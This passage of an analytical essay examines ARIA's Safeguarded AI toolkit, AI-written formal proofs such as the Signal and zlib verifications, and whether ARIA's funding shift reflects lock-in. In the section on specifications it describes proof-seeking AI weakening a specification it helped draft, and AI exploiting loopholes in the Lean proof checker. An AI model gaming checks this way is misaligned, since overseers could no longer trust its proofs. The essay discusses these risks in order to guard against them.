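The design has to combine this checking with a separate copy for every agent. This is not difficult for theorems, because a theorem that follows from fixed axioms stays true whatever else people prove. But changes to a description of the world can conflict. In the cable example, both agents could have supplied valid proofs for their changes and still have produced an invalid model when the changes were combined. The database therefore has to check each merge as well as each write, and agents will sometimes have to return to work they believed they had finished.

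Ammann called these features "desiderata" and did not say which of them existed. The table compares them with the tools above.

| Planned feature | Nearest existing tool |
|---|---|
| Structured storage | CatColab stores models as structured documents, and the Geolog prototype stores facts and rules |
| Merging that respects the model's rules | Automerge merges edits automatically, and the Geolog prototype records versions |
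| Writes that need a valid proof | The Geolog prototype lets users declare rules and derives facts from them |
| A separate copy for each agent | Automerge already works this way for documents, and faster syncing was in testing |

Work on the first and last rows is well advanced, partly because Ink & Switch had already spent years on such problems. The middle two rows, which would set the backend apart from ordinary collaborative software, are at an early stage.

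Ammann wants the interface teams to build interfaces that help people write specifications with AI, find hidden assumptions in them, and keep track of research that moves much faster than they can read. Dalrymple had planned to judge this work by reviews from the programme's own teams. Those reviews would show whether the tools suit the people building them, but a grid engineer might disagree.

### How well the pieces fit together

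ARIA's surveys of the teams are confidential, so outsiders have to judge integration from papers and code.

The projects are linked, but through a small group of people. Capucci and Myers hold separate ARIA grants, and their joint paper builds on the framework of Libkind and Myers. They thank Giacobbe and David Corfield, who lead two other ARIA projects, and hope to incorporate the kind of certificates Giacobbe works on. Owen Lynch connects the theory to the software. Baez listed him on Myers's theory team, and he wrote the type theory that lets CatColab users join models. He also works on Geolog. CatColab stores its documents with Automerge, and Ink & Switch supported the rebuild this required.

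The rest of the 22 projects have fewer links to the toolkit. One of them, led by Ohad Kammar in Edinburgh, was meant to offer a possible common framework for the others' work, based on a theory of probability called quasi-Borel spaces. ARIA now lists that project as closed. Choosing one framework was probably unavoidable, because nobody could have merged them all by 2027, but it means ARIA paid for a good deal of theory that the toolkit may never use.

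The software implements the theory of models much better than the theory of proofs. A CatColab user can already join two models by a method based on the programme's mathematics. But she can't attach a Lyapunov function to each and have CatColab work out whether the combined model is stable, because Capucci and Myers's rules exist only on paper.

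## Can AI now write the proofs, and with whose tools?

Nobody can yet use the programme's toolkit to certify a power grid, but engineers have had working tools for proving properties of software for decades. They rarely used these tools because each proof took so much skilled labour.

### Why verified software stayed rare

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs out of one another's memory. Researchers in Australia proved that its code does what its specification requires. The work took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, an operating system with 30 million lines would take about 87,000 person-years, and probably more, because the effort has tended to grow faster than the size of the software.

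Much of the labour goes into finding invariants, which are facts that every step of a program preserves. "At least one light is red" was the invariant in the traffic-light proof. A kernel needs many invariants, and a small change to the code can break several at once. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Coq.

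Formal verification could produce impressive results when it was funded. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) recounts that teams in DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, built verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break. On one of the aircraft, a helicopter that can carry a pilot, seL4 kept ordinary, unverified software in a separate compartment from the flight controls. The attackers began with control of one compartment and could not get out of it or disturb the flight. The engineers had protected the whole aircraft by verifying the barriers between its parts, without verifying everything on it. The attackers' failure also gave some evidence that the engineers had chosen the right properties to prove, which no proof could establish.

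Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led HACMS, according to the host's introduction in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. Even so, formal verification spread slowly. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023), a survey of verified systems in real use, reports considerable disagreement about whether the method suited more than a few expensive, life-critical projects. Besides cost, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a Substack essay, points out that suitable tools sometimes don't exist and that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it is available. AI can cut the cost a lot, but it probably won't help as much with organisations that are slow to change.

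### How far the cost has fallen

A 2025 benchmark tested models on "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean.

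Part of the gap comes from how the tools work. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds hints to the code and an automatic solver fills in most of the proof. In Lean, the model has to supply far more of the reasoning. The tasks also differ between languages, so the scores can't be used to rank the tools. The benchmark paper also reports that the best score on a narrower task, adding proofs to existing Dafny programs, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

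Those tasks are small, and the model never has to decide what to prove. Galois, a formal methods company, is using ARIA money to build a more realistic benchmark called Metron, which should show whether models fail because of their reasoning, their training or the tools around them.

Researchers have meanwhile moved on to software that people actually use. In early 2026, the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean. Zlib is a compression library found in nearly every computer. The team then proved that for every file $x$,

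$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

This is a good specification because anyone can read it, but it allows a program that doesn't compress at all. The equation holds if both functions return their input unchanged. It also covers only files that the library compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file that no correct compressor could have produced. Lean, rather than the theorem, gives users some protection against such files, because it stops ordinary Lean programs from corrupting memory.

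In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a much broader effort with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Trying to prove code correct can reveal bugs because a proof of a false claim has to fail somewhere, and the place where it fails often points to the mistake. But a security property usually covers less than the seL4 proof did, so a library can be free of a whole class of security bugs and still give wrong answers.

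The hardest proofs have been in mathematics. OpenAI's AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, came with a machine-checked Lean proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, OpenAI also used Lean for its results on multiplying matrices and computing the Fourier transform, according to two articles by Andreas Maier. AI can evidently find long and original arguments and write them in a form a computer can check. But in these cases mathematicians had settled the definitions decades earlier, and programmers don't have such definitions to start from. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article, Metz points out that someone must first define how an application should behave, and that software is much messier than mathematics.

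### Four weeks on Signal

The most ambitious demonstration on real software is by Google DeepMind. On 10 November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that the company's AI agents had proved the core protections of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. One of these protections is that an attacker who briefly gets into a phone should not be able to read messages sent before the break-in or after the phone has recovered.

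Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the AI agents began by defining in Lean how an Arm processor's instructions and memory behave, and how Linux runs a program. These definitions served as the world model. People and agents then wrote specifications for Signal's cryptography. The reasoning about the protocol took about 1.2 million lines of Lean, and another 5.3 million lines connected it to the individual instructions of the compiled program. Because the proof covers the compiled program and not the source code, a faulty compiler can't introduce a bug that the proof misses.

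These figures add up to 6.5 million lines, although the summary of DeepMind's announcement gives "over three million". The total matters little for trust, since people need to read only the definitions and specifications. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that agents flagged 1% of the codebase for human review. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines, seven times the length of seL4. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about eight working weeks to read them.

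The four weeks are not directly comparable with seL4's 27 person-years. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof covered a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, the researchers also benefited from the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work, and DeepMind did not disclose the cost. Still, four weeks is fast even with that help, because expert teams have historically needed years for work of this kind.

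| Work | Proof tool | Source of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark | Dafny, Verus and Lean | The benchmark supplied it |
| zlib | Lean | The Lean FRO, in one line |
| OpenAI's theorems | Lean | Definitions that mathematicians already shared |
| Signal | Lean | People and AI models together, with experts reviewing every specification |

Lean is becoming the usual choice for such work. Metz lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the start-ups Axiom, Logical Intelligence and &Truth among those hoping to verify software with it. None of the results in the table depended on a new modelling language. When DeepMind needed a model of a processor, its agents wrote one in Lean.

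### What ARIA is paying for

ARIA's call tests whether AI has made proof practical for software that people would install. Each "blue team" builds a component and proves that it has certain security properties. ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and a large computing budget.

The work runs in eight-week sprints. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying. An independent red team, which can watch the work throughout, then spends a week trying to break the result. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees a new target with ARIA. Short sprints suit a field where a target out of reach in September may be easy by March. They also avoid the problem that ended the machine-learning arm, since no team has to commit to a two-year plan based on today's models.

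Teams will have time for about seven sprints between 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027. ARIA estimated that they would budget up to £200,000 a sprint for computing, or up to £1.4m in all, about half the average award. At £100,000 per person-year, the seL4 proof would cost £2.7m today, almost exactly the average award. A team will therefore have to verify a good deal more than another seL4 to show that AI has changed the economics of verification.

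The call offered six examples of suitable targets:

| Target | What the team would prove | Left outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Control software for a private network | Only authorised devices can find and reach the machines they are allowed to use, even after keys or permissions change | The encrypted connection itself, and how people get their identities |
| SSH, used for remote login | Malformed messages can't corrupt memory, and nobody gets a session without valid authentication | The cryptography and the operating system |
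| TLS, used for secure websites | The connection follows the standard and can't fall back to weaker settings | Side channels, hardware and the operating system |
| Output checks for an AI system | Every output passes through every check | Whether the checks are any good |
| A proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | The AI that writes the proofs |
| A runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools and files it has permission for | Whether the agent uses them well |

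In the last two columns, ARIA is asking teams for precise, limited claims. For instance, a proof about the output checks would show that no message can bypass a filter, but a poor filter would still let harmful messages through.

ARIA had planned to fund three to six blue teams, but it later backed eight projects with £22m. The projects cover hardware as well as software. ARIA's programme page mentions two of their aims, which are to contain AI agents and to protect the code on millions of Android devices. It doesn't name the projects or their proof tools, or give any results. If the teams started on time, the red team's report on the first sprint was due around 20 October and its second round of attacks in mid-December. ARIA also opened another round of applications in September. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 30 November as the date for notifying those applicants, but ARIA's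 page had listed no awards.

The teams can choose their own tools. Ammann encouraged applicants to use whatever AI and tooling they could get, and the selection criteria reward heavy use of AI but don't mention the programme's own toolkit. All the verified work that the call suggests building on comes from outside the programme, including seL4 and cryptographic libraries such as HACL* and EverCrypt. ARIA also ruled out projects that would produce only tools.

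### Can anyone describe everything a program might do?

ARIA justifies spending this money on software by arguing that an attack over a network consists only of sending bits to code that runs on hardware. The range of possible behaviour is therefore bounded, and engineers could in principle describe it completely, which would be an implausible claim about a power grid. If they specify what the system may do and prove that it does nothing else, ARIA says, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find".

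A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once, whereas a patch fixes only one. Better bug-finding models help attackers and defenders about equally, as Ammann points out, but defenders also have to get each patch installed.

But ARIA's claim excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, or leaks through physical effects. ARIA cites estimates that attacks that don't involve phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers make up 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave most of the cost untouched. The saving could be smaller still if attackers who lose one route turn to another. ARIA answers that defenders could then concentrate on the remaining routes. That seems right, but it is a more modest aim than leaving attackers with nothing.

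The bits also pass through several layers. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler is correct. A proof about the compiled program, like DeepMind's, assumes that the processor behaves as described. ARIA notes that such descriptions often exist only as hundreds of pages of prose, and that ambiguities in them come to light when two manufacturers' chips behave differently. Each layer that engineers include in the proof removes an assumption, and the remaining assumptions are about physical hardware.

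A more basic difficulty is that the attacker is looking for behaviour the designers didn't intend, while the proof concerns behaviour they wrote down. Let $B$ be everything the program can do, $S$ everything the specification allows, and $G$ everything its users would accept. The checker confirms that

$$B \subseteq S$$

A proof can show that a program does only what its specification allows. Users need the program to do nothing harmful, and the proof guarantees that if the specification rules out all harmful behaviour. No program can check whether it does, because nobody has written down everything that counts as harmful. Any harm a proven program can still do is therefore harm that its specification allows. As AI makes these proofs easier to produce, more of the remaining risk comes from such gaps in specifications.

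ARIA's call lists the Triple Handshake attack on TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, among the past problems that justify a verified version. The attack exploited a flaw in the standard rather than in one company's code, so a program proven to follow the standard of the time would have been vulnerable too. The main attraction of targets like TLS and SSH is that committees have already written down in detail what the software should do, but flaws in those standards limit how much engineers gain from this.

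Specifications can also fail by requiring less than they seem to. Suppose a specification requires that "every registered user's messages stay private", but a mistake in the definition means that nobody counts as registered. Every program then meets the requirement, and the proof is easy. A person writing the proof by hand would probably notice that it was suspiciously short. An AI system that searches for any proof the checker will accept has no incentive to flag this, and if it also helps to write the specification, it may weaken the requirement until a proof goes through. This is presumably why DeepMind had experts review every specification that its models helped to draft.

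DeepMind also tested its method by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failure to prove the code secure would have been, and it shows that the specification excludes those two bugs. But two bugs are a small sample, and the test can't show that the specification excludes kinds of mistakes nobody has made yet.

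Anyone relying on these proofs must also trust the proof checker, and nearly all of the recent work uses Lean. A flaw in Lean's core could undermine the zlib, Signal and mathematical proofs together. People rarely stumble on such flaws, but ARIA expects AI to find them, because a system trained to get proofs accepted will use any loophole. Researchers have verified a checker for HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic, down to machine code. ARIA would like someone to do the same for a logic as rich as Lean's without making the checker too slow to use.

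ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so outsiders can look for gaps, but its main defence against a wrong specification is the red team. If the attackers break a verified component, the fault must be in the specification, the assumptions or the checker, rather than a coding error of the kind the proof rules out. Each successful attack should therefore teach the blue teams something that more proving would not. However, the red team may have little time for each system. ARIA planned for it to handle three to five systems in its one week of attacks per sprint, but later decided to fund eight projects.

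## Was enlarging the toolkit a sound update or a case of lock-in?

ARIA's decision was sound if a funder with no earlier commitments would also have put the money into this toolkit, even if other pressures also favoured it. This funder would have had £18m to spend in November 2025 and known everything ARIA knew, but would have signed no contracts, hired nobody and promised nothing. If she would not have funded the toolkit, ARIA's earlier commitments probably influenced the choice more than its stated reasons did.

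She doesn't have to pretend that the toolkit didn't exist. Let $V(x)$ be the value of the toolkit after someone has spent £$x$ million on it, and let $A$ be the value of the best other use of £18m. ARIA had already contracted about £19.6m for theory, software and interfaces, so she should add the money if

$$V(37.6) - V(19.6) > A$$

The earlier contracts matter here only because they change what another £18m can buy. The alternatives in $A$ include keeping the money for a few months and deciding later.

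### Why neither continuing nor cancelling settles it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a general modelling language costs £38m to build and will be worth £30m, but would be worth nothing if left unfinished. Nobody should start it. But once a funder has spent £20m, another £18m buys something worth £30m, so even someone who thinks the project was a mistake should finish it. A sensible funder and one that is locked in may therefore both continue, and a critic can consistently think that the 2024 bet was bad and the 2025 decision was good.

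The cancellations are also weak evidence either way. ARIA had contracted only about 5% of the money planned for the machine-learning arm. A director attached to the toolkit would have made that cut, and so would one who reassessed every part of the programme, because general models were overtaking the arm's work.

A cut within the toolkit is better evidence about lock-in. If Azimuth's account is right, Dalrymple released most of the theory teams from the main project, so he wasn't simply protecting everyone he had recruited. But he was choosing which framework to build the language on, and he doesn't seem to have reconsidered whether to build it.

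### The case for the toolkit

ARIA's best argument uses economists' distinction between substitutes and complements. When coffee gets cheaper, people buy less tea (a substitute) and more coffee filters (a complement). Better general models are a substitute for a team that specialises models, and a complement to a proof checker, because the more proofs AI can find, the more useful it is to be able to state claims precisely and check them. So the same news about AI justified closing one arm and enlarging the other. A funder with no earlier commitments would have found this persuasive. However, the argument applies equally to Lean, so it supports funding some language and some checker, but not necessarily the ones in ARIA's toolkit.

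To justify these, ARIA must meet its own condition for running a programme, which Ammann's thesis opens with: the result must be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". It is doubtful that work on software meets this condition. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that in October 2026 Harmonic extended its AI model, Aristotle, from mathematical proofs to C programs and chip designs. The company had raised $120m the previous November, the month ARIA announced its change of plan. This was about five times the sum ARIA had to reallocate.

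Verifying a physical system takes more than verifying its software. According to CNA, the American fusion laboratory DIII-D credits Aristotle, a commercial tool, with rebuilding part of its reactor's control software in four hours from only a research paper and a 254-word prompt. But a proof about control software covers what the program computes, not how the plasma responds. Covering the plasma requires combining equations, random disturbances and quantities that nobody knows exactly. Companies that sell code verification have little reason to build a general way of doing that before customers ask for it. Dalrymple had this gap in mind in 2024, and it still seems to be open.

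There is also a case for public money, because anyone will be able to use the toolkit after the programme ends and a private company would capture little of that value. Dalrymple told ARIA that the toolkit would be worth more once AI companies had trained models on its problems. But the companies will train on a new language only if they expect people to use it, and people may wait until models can write it. The software will also need maintenance after 2027, which Ammann lists as an open question.

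### The case against it

Published critics of ARIA have mostly objected to things other than lock-in. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, object that the agency gives British public money to American companies. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK. Baez stayed out of the programme because he worries about what people might do with applied mathematics, and Dickson doubted guarantees about the physical world before ARIA had hired anyone. None of them argues that ARIA kept the toolkit because it was already committed to it. The arguments below are inferences from the programme's documents and from what other people have built.

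The most obvious objection is that AI already proves hard things in existing tools, mainly Lean. The Signal, zlib and OpenAI proofs all came in 2026, so our funder couldn't have known about them in November 2025. She would have known that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, and that off-the-shelf models solved only 27% of the Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark. From the scores alone, she could reasonably have thought that Lean wouldn't be enough. But Dalrymple had just cancelled the machine-learning arm because he expected general models to acquire the missing abilities anyway. By the same forecast, they would soon be writing difficult proofs in Lean too.

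Models also have far more Lean in their training data than they will have of any new language. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has grown since 2017 to roughly two million lines, and AI is now adding Lean code much faster than people did. Kolm, the programme's own proof assistant, has nothing comparable, and Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution in mid-2026 that programmers were only starting to write it.

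Dalrymple's answer is to connect the two systems. Kolm is meant to work inside Lean as a tactic, a command that tries to fill in part of a proof, and to accept theorems that Lean has already checked. Models could then keep writing Lean and use Kolm only where it helps. This deals with much of the training-data problem, but it requires trusting Lean's checker as well as Kolm's. It also leaves unclear how much of Kolm has to be a separate system.

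He wants a separate system because of scale. He expects future gains to come from "a million geniuses in a data center" rather than one enormous intellect, so Kolm is first of all a database in which many agents can build one proof together. Ammann similarly wants to avoid having every proof wait for a single checker. DeepMind's agents produced millions of lines of Lean in four weeks, so the existing tools hadn't yet become an obstacle at that size, though scale may still turn out to matter a great deal.

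Other people are working on parts of the same problem. *Formal Reasoning using Distributed Assertions* (Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller) describes a way for different proof assistants to share results. When one system has checked a theorem, it publishes a statement saying so, and any other system whose users trust the publisher can use the theorem without rechecking the proof. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a registry of Lean projects that checks each proof against a separate list of theorem statements and lets human experts sign off on the statements. This is a small version of something ARIA wants its interface teams to provide. HASH, which has its own ARIA funding, says that Ammann's requirements for the backend closely match software it has been building for years, including a database engine it recently released separately. HASH has an interest in saying so as a supplier,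 but if it is even partly right, an uncommitted funder would have asked about adapting existing software before paying for a new backend.

### New purposes for the same mathematics

As the original plan weakened, Dalrymple gave the toolkit more purposes, though the mathematics hardly changed. By mid-2026 he wanted it not only for physical systems but also for software, hardware, "more informal knowledge" and proofs that AIs could show one another.

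New purposes for the same toolkit may suggest lock-in, but people also often find new uses for a general tool. A fairer test is whether anyone starting from the new purposes alone would choose this design. A verified firewall handles discrete messages, so its designers need neither σ-compact state spaces nor Knightian uncertainty. AIs that prove things to one another need a checker they can all rely on, and Lean may already be one. Large fleets of agents might well need a better database. The new purposes therefore give some support to the backend but almost none to the modelling theory. The case for that theory still depends on physical systems, which ARIA has made a lower priority.

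The people best placed to tell Dalrymple whether the theory was promising also had reasons to hope it was. Baez thought it remarkable how many of Britain's applied category theorists were involved, and noted that ARIA largely funds the Topos Institute's British branch. Capucci wrote that the work could be "a great showcase of the merits of category theory". This isn't improper, and every field needs its own experts to judge it. But a panel of Lean developers would probably have recommended extending Lean, and a panel of control engineers might have asked for better certificates. A funder choosing between these approaches would have wanted to hear from all three groups, and ARIA may have consulted them in private.

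ARIA's programme page says that the toolkit is becoming broader and more ambitious but, oddly, that the toolkit teams' contracts, funding and objectives are staying the same. Both can be true if the £18m went to new teams, or if ARIA had already raised the existing awards. Neither the page nor Ammann's thesis names the recipients. Stable contracts let researchers get on with their work, but a funder who believed that AI had changed the toolkit's purpose would normally want to renegotiate what the teams were to deliver.

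### Paying before the results were in

The timing is harder to defend. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that the tooling work was fully funded. The software teams' 12-month reviews were not due until June at the earliest, and the theorists' definition of the language was not due until September. ARIA therefore allocated the money before it had the most useful evidence for deciding whether to do so.

A rough calculation shows what waiting might have been worth. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the language will prove workable, that £18m will then produce benefits worth £60m, and that otherwise it will produce nothing. Committing everything at once has an expected net value of

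$$0.4 \times 60 - 18 = £6\text{m}$$

Now suppose the funder spends £3m on finding out and commits the other £15m only if the answer is yes:

$$0.4 \times (60 - 18) - 0.6 \times 3 = £15\text{m}$$

Waiting is much better in this case if the delay does no harm. But the programme ends in late 2027, so it had about 25 months left at the end of November 2025 and would have about 15 left at the end of September 2026. If the benefits shrink in proportion, from £60m to £36m, the second figure falls to £5.4m and the two policies are about equal.

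The figures are invented, and a few small changes would tip the balance either way, but they do show the deadline's role in the decision. The end date gave ARIA a respectable reason to commit early, but it is itself one of the past commitments that the test requires setting aside. A funder starting afresh could have given the work until 2030 and paid for it in stages.

She would probably have paid for the mathematics of joining uncertain physical models, because hardly anyone else was going to, and asked the teams to build it on top of Lean unless they could show why not. She would have needed much more persuading to fund a new proof database, and she would have released the money in instalments. If that is right, ARIA updated in the right direction, but its commitments help to explain the size and timing of the new spending. Someone who expects large numbers of agents to outgrow Lean within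 a year or two will judge ARIA less harshly.

### Codd, the Fifth Generation and Cyc

Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, published the relational model, the programme's chosen precedent, in 1970. His paper was eleven pages long, and the theory cost IBM little more than his salary. The company already sold a successful database of an older kind and was slow to develop the idea. Its researchers built a prototype between 1974 and 1979, and the firm that became Oracle sold the first commercial version in 1979. IBM released its main relational product, DB2, in 1983, 13 years after Codd's paper.

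The comparison helps ARIA in one respect, since an observer in 1975 could easily have dismissed Codd's model as elegant but too slow to use. It is less encouraging in others. The programme's definition was to run to about 300 pages, while Codd's readers could grasp his central idea in an afternoon. A group at Berkeley also began building its own system, Ingres, without IBM paying it to. And the alternative to Codd's model in 1970 was much worse than Lean is today, because programmers had to write out step by step how to find each record.

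Japan's Fifth Generation project is the best-known case of a government choosing a formalism in advance. The trade ministry ran it from 1982 to 1992 and spent more than ¥50bn, or about $400m. It bet on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer answers questions by searching for proofs. The project's engineers built parallel computers for such programs, and the machines worked. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted special ones. The ministry later gave the software away, but few people outside the project adopted it. The project's defenders point to the researchers it trained.

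Japan's Fifth Generation machines competed with ordinary computers, whereas a proof checker becomes more useful as AI improves. In this respect the machine-learning arm, which ARIA cancelled early, resembles the Fifth Generation more than the toolkit does. But the toolkit competes with Lean, which improves every month with other people's money. The Japanese experience also suggests that releasing software freely is not enough to make people adopt it.

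Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in Texas in 1984, is a different kind of warning. He wanted to write down human common sense as formal statements that a computer could reason with. By his death in 2023, the project had taken about $200m and 2,000 person-years, by common estimates. Cyc found some paying customers but never acquired the general common sense Lenat wanted, and language models trained on ordinary text surpassed it. The comparison is unfair to the toolkit itself, because Dalrymple designed a language with no built-in list of the world's contents to avoid such an effort. It applies better to his hope that perhaps hundreds of thousands of scientists will audit a formal model of the world written in that language. AI could now draft most of the statements, which it could not do for Lenat, but people would still have to check them.

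We remember these cases because they turned out so well or so badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often such investments succeed. Still, outsiders chose to start building on Codd's idea within a few years, and that never happened on any scale with the other two.

### Signs that would separate the two readings

Adoption of the toolkit counts as evidence only if nobody paid the adopter to use it. HASH's interest doesn't qualify, and neither would a pilot run by the Topos Institute. An AI company that trained its models on the toolkit's problems would qualify, as would a grid operator that used CatColab at its own expense. The programme's eight cybersecurity teams may also provide evidence. ARIA pays them but lets them choose their tools, and its call for proposals requires them to publish their specifications and proofs, so anyone will be able to see whether a team picked up Kolm or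 another part of the toolkit once it was usable. If none has by November 2027, that will be only mild evidence for lock-in, because Dalrymple doesn't expect useful modelling tools until the end of that year.

People can define almost any mathematics in Lean given enough time, so better evidence would be a task that is practical in the toolkit but not in Lean. One fair trial would give the same AI model the same problem and budget in both systems. For example, the AI might be given a model of a power grid with random failures and a model of an epidemic with an unknown infection rate, each with its own certificate, and have to prove a bound on the risk of blackouts in the combined system. Someone would then change one substation and measure how much of the proof each system had to recheck. Reviewers would also record how long they took to understand the assumptions. If the work took a day in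 the toolkit and a month in Lean, the investment would look wise. If a modest Lean library did nearly as well, ARIA should probably have funded that instead.

ARIA could supply the remaining sign now by publishing the conditions under which it would stop. It can close a software project after 12 months, and the cybersecurity call sets out in detail how ARIA will judge those teams, including whether anyone is likely to deploy what they build. Ammann's thesis contains nothing similar for the toolkit as a whole. A useful rule would include a date and a number. For instance, ARIA might say that it will put the remaining money towards moving the theory into Lean if, by September 2027, no unpaid team is using the backend and the backend hasn't beaten Lean on an agreed set of problems. A funder confident in the toolkit would lose little by publishing such a rule, if it did so before knowing the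 results.
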